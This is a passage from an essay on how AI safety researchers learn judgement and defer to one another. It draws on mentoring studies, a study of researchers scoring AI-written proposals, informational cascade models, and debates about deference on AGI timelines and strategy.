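Ines's corrections reflect her opinions, though, which may be wrong. If she picks the better of two projects 75% of the time, a perfect copy of her would too. Tomas would find it very hard to spot her mistakes, because ten results of his own are too few to distinguish someone who is right 75% of the time from someone who is right 60% of the time. Mentoring is a good way to reach a mentor's level, but to find her mistakes he needs the results of research, or a second mentor who disagrees with her.

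By 2025 Nanda had mentored about fifty people, and his interviewer said seven of them were doing important work at leading AI companies. We can't tell from this how much he taught them, because he could choose promising people and there is no comparison group.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi made such a comparison for other sciences in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020). They used records of nearly 40,000 scientists who published 1.2 million papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. They compared students of mentors who later won scientific prizes with similar students of mentors who had similar records and reputations but didn't win. The prizewinners' students had trained before the prize, when their mentors could not yet lend them its prestige.

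Students of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win a prize, be elected to the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field by other measures. They were also more likely to pioneer their own topics. The most successful students worked on original topics rather than their mentor's, and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with the mentor.

Ma and her co-authors suggest that these mentors passed on tacit knowledge of how to do and present celebrated research. The finding about topics supports this, because if students had only inherited conclusions about what to study, those who kept to the mentor's subject should have done best. Students seem instead to have learned how to choose a problem and then chosen different ones, as they would if they were using the mentor's model to reach new conclusions.

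Other explanations remain possible. Nobody assigned the students to mentors at random, and the best mentors may have noticed talent that doesn't show up in a publication record. They may also have introduced their students to the people who award prizes. Winning a prize takes recognition as well as good judgement, and in AI safety a researcher could win recognition for work that didn't reduce the risk. The study therefore makes it plausible that judgement passes from mentor to student, at least in sciences where others can eventually tell good work from bad.

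### How far researchers' judgements match

If AI safety researchers acquire a common judgement from one another, they should agree about which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience score 135 short, AI-written research proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with the scores of the two researchers in the other pair to test whether those preferences were more than personal.

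The researchers agreed poorly when they worked alone, and discussion helped little, if at all. After discussion, agreement with the outsiders rose from 59% to 68% on judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about, but fell from 53% to 49% over all judgements. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the 68% rests on only 65 comparisons. Talking to a colleague may have mainly taught researchers which of their opinions deserved confidence. Averaging the two partners' earlier scores gave 57%, so the discussion may have added something that those scores didn't contain.

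Baig and colleagues also recorded the conversations and had an AI sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
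| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| They differed over how far the proposal had to answer the question that prompted it | 5% |
| Other causes | 19% |

A short conversation can clear up a misreading or point someone to a paper they missed. It can do much less to resolve differences in expectations and weights, which make up 44% of the table. Expectations are close to what people mean by a model, and weights are close to what they mean by taste. In one discussion, a researcher defended a proposal as the simplest first step, and her partner disliked it because it wasn't novel. They learned each other's reasons without acquiring each other's judgement, so they agreed to disagree and their rankings stayed the same.

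A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had too little time to form a considered opinion. They spent about six minutes on their own with each proposal and four more discussing it. A mentor and a student who argued about proposals every week for a year might well converge much further.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, out of five, after discussion. They then drew a score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair, and estimated that the higher-scoring proposal matched the first researcher's preference 77% of the time. When the same researcher from the other discussion pair had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but only 50 of the 92 pairs of proposals allowed this check.

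So researchers share some judgement about clear cases, but the test can't show how they came to share it. All ten came from one fellowship and one research centre, so they may agree because they have had the same mentors, read the same posts and talked to the same people. The test also can't show whether their judgement is good, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which turned out better.

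The best AI model's lower score of 60% is relevant to transfer because such models learn mainly from text, and have presumably been trained on far more of AI safety researchers' writing than any newcomer could read. But the gap alone doesn't show that taste can't be learned by reading, because part of it arose from the models giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 69%.

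Tests in other fields show a similar gap between the form of research and the choice of what to do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six AI models read the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with what people in those areas published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest marks to ideas that no human paper shared, so the models hadn't simply found good directions that people had overlooked. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions.

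Baig and colleagues also gave the models examples of how particular researchers had scored and commented on other proposals, which is a small version of learning from a mentor's judgements. The examples helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on simple habits in a researcher's scoring. One model predicted a researcher's next score on the grounds that she was a cautious scorer who mostly gave threes and marked down ideas that relied on synthetic data. Tomas could learn the same sort of thing about Ines in a week, but he would still have to ask her what she thinks is wrong with synthetic data.

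## What widespread deference does to a research field

If ten newcomers learn to judge research from Ines, they will probably pick up her blind spots and be poorly placed to notice them. Each newcomer's choice may still be sensible, because she knows more than they do, but it harms the field, which ends up with eleven people making the same mistakes. Economists have a model of how a group can go wrong in this way even when every member reasons perfectly.

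### How a sensible crowd goes wrong

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, studied people who face the same choice one after another. Each person can see what earlier people chose, but not what they knew. An informational cascade begins when someone's best choice is to follow the others, whatever her own information suggests.

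Suppose newcomers decide one after another whether to join a new research agenda, which is equally likely to be worthwhile or worthless. Each reads about it and forms an impression that has a 60% chance of being right, independently of everyone else's.

Asha chooses first, so she follows her impression. If she joins, Boris can tell that she liked the agenda. He joins if he likes it too. If he doesn't, the two impressions cancel out and he flips a coin.

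Clara chooses third. If Asha and Boris made different choices, their impressions must have been opposite, so she learns nothing from them and follows her own. But suppose both joined. Asha certainly liked the agenda, and Boris probably did, though he may have disliked it and flipped a coin. Even if Clara dislikes the agenda, she should still think there is a 53% chance it is worthwhile, so she joins. She would also have joined if she liked it, so David, who chooses next, learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

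If the agenda is worthless, there is a 16% chance that Asha and Boris both wrongly like it, and a 12% chance that only Asha likes it but Boris joins on a coin flip. That makes a 28% chance that both join and everyone follows them. There is a 48% chance that both stay away and everyone else does too. In the remaining 24% of cases, Clara starts the process again. Wrong and right cascades therefore occur in the ratio 28 to 48, so the crowd ends up wrong 37% of the time. Adding more people doesn't help, because the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is already below 0.1%.

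Someone who ignored everyone else would be wrong 40% of the time, so the crowd is barely more accurate than one person judging alone. It would be far more accurate if people could see one another's impressions and go with the majority.

| People so far | Last person's chance of error if she sees earlier choices | If she sees earlier impressions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 35% |
| 11 | 37% | 25% |
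| 101 | 37% | 2% |
| 1,001 | 37% | Less than one in a billion |

Real information cascades can be harmful. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reports that patients waiting for a transplant have refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them.

A cascade is also easy to break. Even if a thousand people have joined the agenda, their choices provide no more evidence than two people's impressions would. One piece of public evidence, even if slightly weaker than a single person's impression, is enough to make the next person use her own judgement again. Researchers in a cascade can therefore seem very sure of something and then suddenly change their minds.

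### Cascades in the laboratory

People in experiments do form cascades, though less reliably than in the model. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had students guess which of two urns an experimenter was using. Both urns held balls with the same two labels, but a different label made up two thirds of the balls in each. The students took turns drawing a ball in private and then guessing, and each knew the earlier guesses. They earned money for correct guesses. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which they were possible.

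*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments of this kind and found that people follow others too little. The average player went against her own information only if the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, though anything better than even odds should have been enough. Other economists have argued that the paper's test can find errors where there are none.

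If he is right, stubborn players earn less but help later players, because their choices still reveal what they knew. Suppose all the newcomers in the 60% example insisted on odds of 2 to 1 before copying. Copying would then start only when one choice was three ahead of the other, and the crowd would end up wrong 23% of the time instead of 37%.

In *Self-correcting information cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran much longer sequences of decisions, in which the theory predicts severe cascades. But the cascades they saw were short-lived and kept re-forming, and when the crowd switched answers, it usually switched to the correct one.

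The 37% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for people who each bring new information. Newcomers who have all read the same introductions to AI risk often have none to add.

### Whether researchers can share too much

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher of science Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who chose repeatedly between a method whose success rate they knew and a new one that could be better or worse. Each scientist used whichever method she thought was better, and updated on her own results and those of the colleagues she heard from. Groups in which each scientist heard from only two others settled on the better method more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone else, though they took longer.

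Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 51%. In a trial on 1,000 patients, the new treatment has about a one-in-four chance of curing fewer than half. If every doctor hears of that result and believes it, they all return to the old treatment, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If only a few hear of it, the others keep testing the new treatment.

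Zollman later gave a real example. In 1954, a study of more than 1,000 stomach samples found no bacteria, and most doctors stopped considering bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it.

His result is less general than it first seemed. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, varied the model's assumptions and found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, with few scientists, little data and methods that are nearly equally good. If the new treatment cured 60% of patients, a trial of 1,000 would almost never mislead anyone, and doctors would do best to share all their results.

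AI safety probably counts as hard in this sense, though its researchers can't test an agenda directly the way Zollman's scientists test a method. Newcomers who hear less from experienced researchers would also lose the mentoring that improves their judgement. Stubbornness may be a less harmful way to keep unpopular ideas alive. In a 2010 paper, Zollman found that simulated scientists who start with extreme beliefs also keep testing for longer. But groups with both extreme beliefs and limited communication kept disagreeing and never settled on the truth.

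### Whom people trusted on AI timelines

Sam Clarke suspected in 2022 that people were copying one another's AI timelines. He noticed that they often told each other a date but rarely how they had arrived at it. He worried that people were treating these dates as independent impressions when they all came from the same ten or so people.

Widespread deference can make people much too confident. Suppose Leah starts at even odds that AGI will arrive within five years, and then five colleagues tell her that it will. If each has worked it out separately, and each opinion doubles the odds, she should be 97% sure. If all five heard it from one forecaster, she should be only 67% sure.

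In the survey of 91 forum users that he ran that October, respondents named Ajeya Cotra at least twice as often as anyone else, apart from themselves. Cotra had written a long report forecasting AI from the computing power of the human brain. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anybody below them.

Clarke and his co-author thought Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar assumptions, so a newcomer who consulted all three was getting something closer to one independent view than three. The survey's respondents were volunteers, and their favourites may have changed since. There may also have been even fewer independent sources than the survey suggests, if some of the less popular names were deferring to the popular ones.

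A commenter on Clarke's post once tried to trace a forecast to its source. In 2018, more than a dozen people told him that AI was about to reach some new level of ability. When he asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted thought so. He asked a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The forecast came true about a year later, but anyone who had counted the dozen as separate sources would have been far more confident than the evidence justified.

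TsviBT thought in November 2025 that the problem persisted. He wrote that most of the money and effort spent on reducing extinction risk from AI was based on the presumption that AGI was less than a decade away. He considered this consensus somewhat overconfident and less of a consensus than it seemed. He wanted people who had no argument of their own that they would defend in a debate to admit it and to name the people they relied on, so that he could criticise those people's arguments. Since then, forecasters such as Kokotajlo have moved to even earlier dates, and the consensus may well be right, but that wouldn't mean people had reached it independently.

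### Yudkowsky and the neglect of persuasion

TsviBT's main example of a harmful cascade comes from his own career. In 2016, if someone asked why he worked on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, he would explain how it might help researchers control what an AI values. In *The problem of graceful deference*, he wishes he had said "mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that the subject seemed interesting and that he knew mathematics. His longer explanation was also true, but it hid how he had chosen the subject.

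TsviBT considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on extinction risk from AGI, but believes deferring to him still did harm. The field seems to have put too much into technical research and too little into "social victory", meaning convincing everyone not to build AGI. TsviBT calls this a correlated failure, in which many people made the same mistake because they deferred to the same person, and he doesn't blame Yudkowsky alone for it.

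The 1992 model shows one way a group can suffer from following its best member. Suppose everyone is right 60% of the time except the person who chooses first. If she is right 61% of the time, the second person does best to copy her even when he disagrees. Everyone else then copies her too, and the crowd is wrong 39% of the time. If she is right only 59% of the time, the second person uses his own judgement, later people learn from both, and the crowd is wrong 34% of the time. A leader who was right 90% of the time would be well worth copying. Copying hurts the group when the leader is accurate enough that each person does best to copy her, but less accurate than the group would be if the people right after her used their own judgement.

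Other people in the field also think it neglected persuasion. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, three of the 17 experts interviewed said that the field had historically underrated public support and policy, but they explained this differently. One of them, Jamie Bernardi, blamed a general mistrust of governments, and another, Holly Elmore, thought people wanted a technical solution because they enjoyed technical work. A field full of people who like mathematics might have neglected persuasion even if they had all thought for themselves, so deference may explain only part of the mistake. It is also hard to know whether a campaign against AGI would have persuaded anyone in 2010, when AI could do so little.

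Wei Dai, who had argued against several of Yudkowsky's judgements at the time, thought that people need not have deferred to him on strategy at all. In his view, Yudkowsky had made several obvious mistakes:

- He aimed to solve the problem by building safe AGI, without worrying enough that others would be inspired to try building AGI too.
- He thought a small team could win that race while also making its AI safe.
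- He expected faster progress on problems such as decision theory, which researchers still haven't solved.
- He paid too little attention to dangers other than a takeover by misaligned AI.
- He wrote so confidently that people deferred to him too much, and he didn't discourage them.

Dai suggested that Yudkowsky explained the background to the problem well, and that people wrongly inferred from this that he was also good at choosing what to do about it. They could have learned the background from him, looked for considerations he had missed, and formed their own judgement about strategy.

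TsviBT replied that he opposed this deference too. His point was that following even the best strategist had turned out badly. But he said people will keep deferring on many questions, because nobody can master every question that matters to them, and he wanted to know how they could do it with less harm. He also thought that explaining the background so well was strong evidence of skill at strategy, and that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to improve the chances of social victory, by building the community that worries about AI.

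A newcomer in 2016 who read both men would have struggled to tell which was the better strategist, so Dai's standard is demanding for a beginner. It is more reasonable for someone who had spent years in the field. They could have accepted Yudkowsky's account of the danger and still asked whether persuading people might work, without becoming an expert on everything else. Dai asked why so few did. TsviBT said that people naturally want to defer, partly because it keeps them in agreement with their group about what matters. He denied that being paid by an institute Yudkowsky had founded was a reason, and said the salary had made him feel more obliged to think for himself.

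### A close-knit field

Eight of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* said the field was too insular, and four said its members think for themselves too little. One of the four, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer "when they don't even realize they're deferring". Bernardi found the reliance on a few thinkers more worrying now that governments listen to the field.

Yet the interviewer found more disagreement with the standard views than he had expected, and thought the field was more divided on important questions than an outsider might think. A cascade would look much the same, because the people in it would make similar choices in public but have a wide range of private impressions. But the interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, so they may disagree more than the field as a whole does.

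Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how the field's money, jobs and friendships overlap. The article appeared in late 2025 on a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, one of the funders it discusses. Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and a small group of like-minded donors paid for much of new researchers' training. Many researchers in the San Francisco area have close friends or partners at the AI companies or at other safety organisations. They often publish on their own forums instead of in journals, where outsiders would review their work.

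The article's main example of a possible bandwagon is mechanistic interpretability, a branch of interpretability research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability kept reinventing existing methods.

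A surge of interest may be a cascade, in which people join mainly because others have, but newcomers may also have joined because the research was good or because it offered jobs and grants. One way to tell is to see how they react to contrary evidence. In a cascade, a little of it should send many of them elsewhere, whereas people who joined for the funding will probably stay as long as the funding does. Google DeepMind announced in the same week that it was pulling back from some of this work, but we would need a record of what other researchers did next, and why, to learn which explanation was right.

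Insularity also has the advantage of speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Hiring is quicker when a colleague already knows the candidate. But people in a close-knit group can dismiss outsiders as automatically as they trust insiders. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Clarke's post, called this "anti-deference". If everyone in the group dismisses a particular sceptic, members who hear that person say AGI is far off may become more confident that it is near.

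### Ways to defer with less harm

In a follow-up, *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), TsviBT advises people to say when they are deferring, and to whom. He thinks it is most respectable to solve a problem oneself and show the solution, and least respectable to defer while pretending not to. He considers deferring openly respectable enough. For example, someone who took a view from a forecaster can tell critics to argue with the forecaster, and can also say what would make them stop trusting the forecaster, such as a run of plausible arguments that later turned out to be wrong.

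In one of the wordings Clarke suggested for timelines, the speaker admits to simply deferring to Cotra, who has apparently thought about the question more than anyone else. Knowing this, Leah could avoid counting one forecaster five times. She could also check whether the forecaster really holds the view, and discount it if she knows of a flaw in the forecaster's work. A commenter on TsviBT's earlier post worried that people who only name a source would stop offering arguments for others to test. TsviBT agreed that people should give both their source and their arguments if they can.

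TsviBT goes further and says that the field could have avoided its failure over persuasion if people had deferred just as much but said they were doing so. This seems too optimistic. In the agenda example, David already knows that Clara would have copied the others whatever she thought, and the cascade continues anyway. If every researcher in 2016 had said "because Yudkowsky does", outsiders would have seen more clearly how little independent support his strategy had, but the researchers would still have been doing technical work.

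To stop the cascade, Clara has to say what she thought before she looked at the others. If she announces that she is joining but didn't like the agenda, David and the rest of the group learn her impression without her having to act on it. Like Lewis, TsviBT therefore wants people to report the probability they had before adjusting it towards anyone else's. This is the most useful of the remedies because it could move a group from the middle column of the table towards the right-hand one.

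Sharing impressions works best if people write theirs down before hearing anyone else's, as the researchers who scored proposals for *TASTE* did. Speaking order matters too. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a group may do better if its best-informed members choose last, but say they can't easily see how that order would arise by itself. A research lead can arrange it in a meeting by asking the newest person first.

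A third remedy, used by a commenter under *Dangers of deference*, is to defer about what to investigate instead of what to believe. TsviBT agreed that this seemed a better place to defer. If a trusted colleague announces something surprising and three people check it separately, the group gains three new pieces of evidence. But people who take their questions from the same person will all neglect the same things. TsviBT himself deferred in this way when he worked on decision theory because Yudkowsky did. The remedy is good for testing existing claims but poor for finding what the whole field has overlooked.

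TsviBT admits that he uses these tools only a bit. He has also mentored many newcomers and watched them go around workshops asking established researchers what was important and what to work on. He tried to show them that they were adopting a consensus to defer to, and why that mattered, but never found a way to get this across.

### How much effort this deserves

Nanda would spend no more than 5% of his effort on the health of the community. A commenter on his post thought the community's health mattered more. The commenter wrote that the arguments for the long-term importance of AGI safety had been quite underdeveloped about two years earlier, but that many more people had since published their inside views and the arguments were now in much better shape.

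Nanda replied that the total benefit might be large even if the benefit per person who tried was small. He thought the better question was what would happen if the least enthusiastic people stopped trying. A few people probably produce most of the benefit, and he guessed that those most willing to give up were the least likely to be among them. He wasn't confident of this, and by the end the commenter wasn't confident either way.

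The agenda example partly supports Nanda. Going from 11 independent impressions to 101 cuts the chance of error by about 23 percentage points, while adding another 900 can cut it by only the remaining two. In a field of several thousand people, not everyone needs to form their own view on every question, as long as enough people do and the others can see their conclusions.

His guess about who would give up is less convincing. He nearly gave up himself, and the Finnish data scientist, who knew more about AI than most newcomers, spent years avoiding the question. People may stop trying because they are anxious, not because they have little to add.

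People have little personal incentive to do this work. Clara gets a slightly more accurate answer by copying, and only the people after her are worse off. TsviBT includes a version of this in his list of unsolved problems, saying that it is often not worth any one person's time to investigate a question just to stop deferring on it, even though the whole group would gain if somebody did. A funder could pay a few people to investigate such a question separately and publish their reasons before they compare answers.
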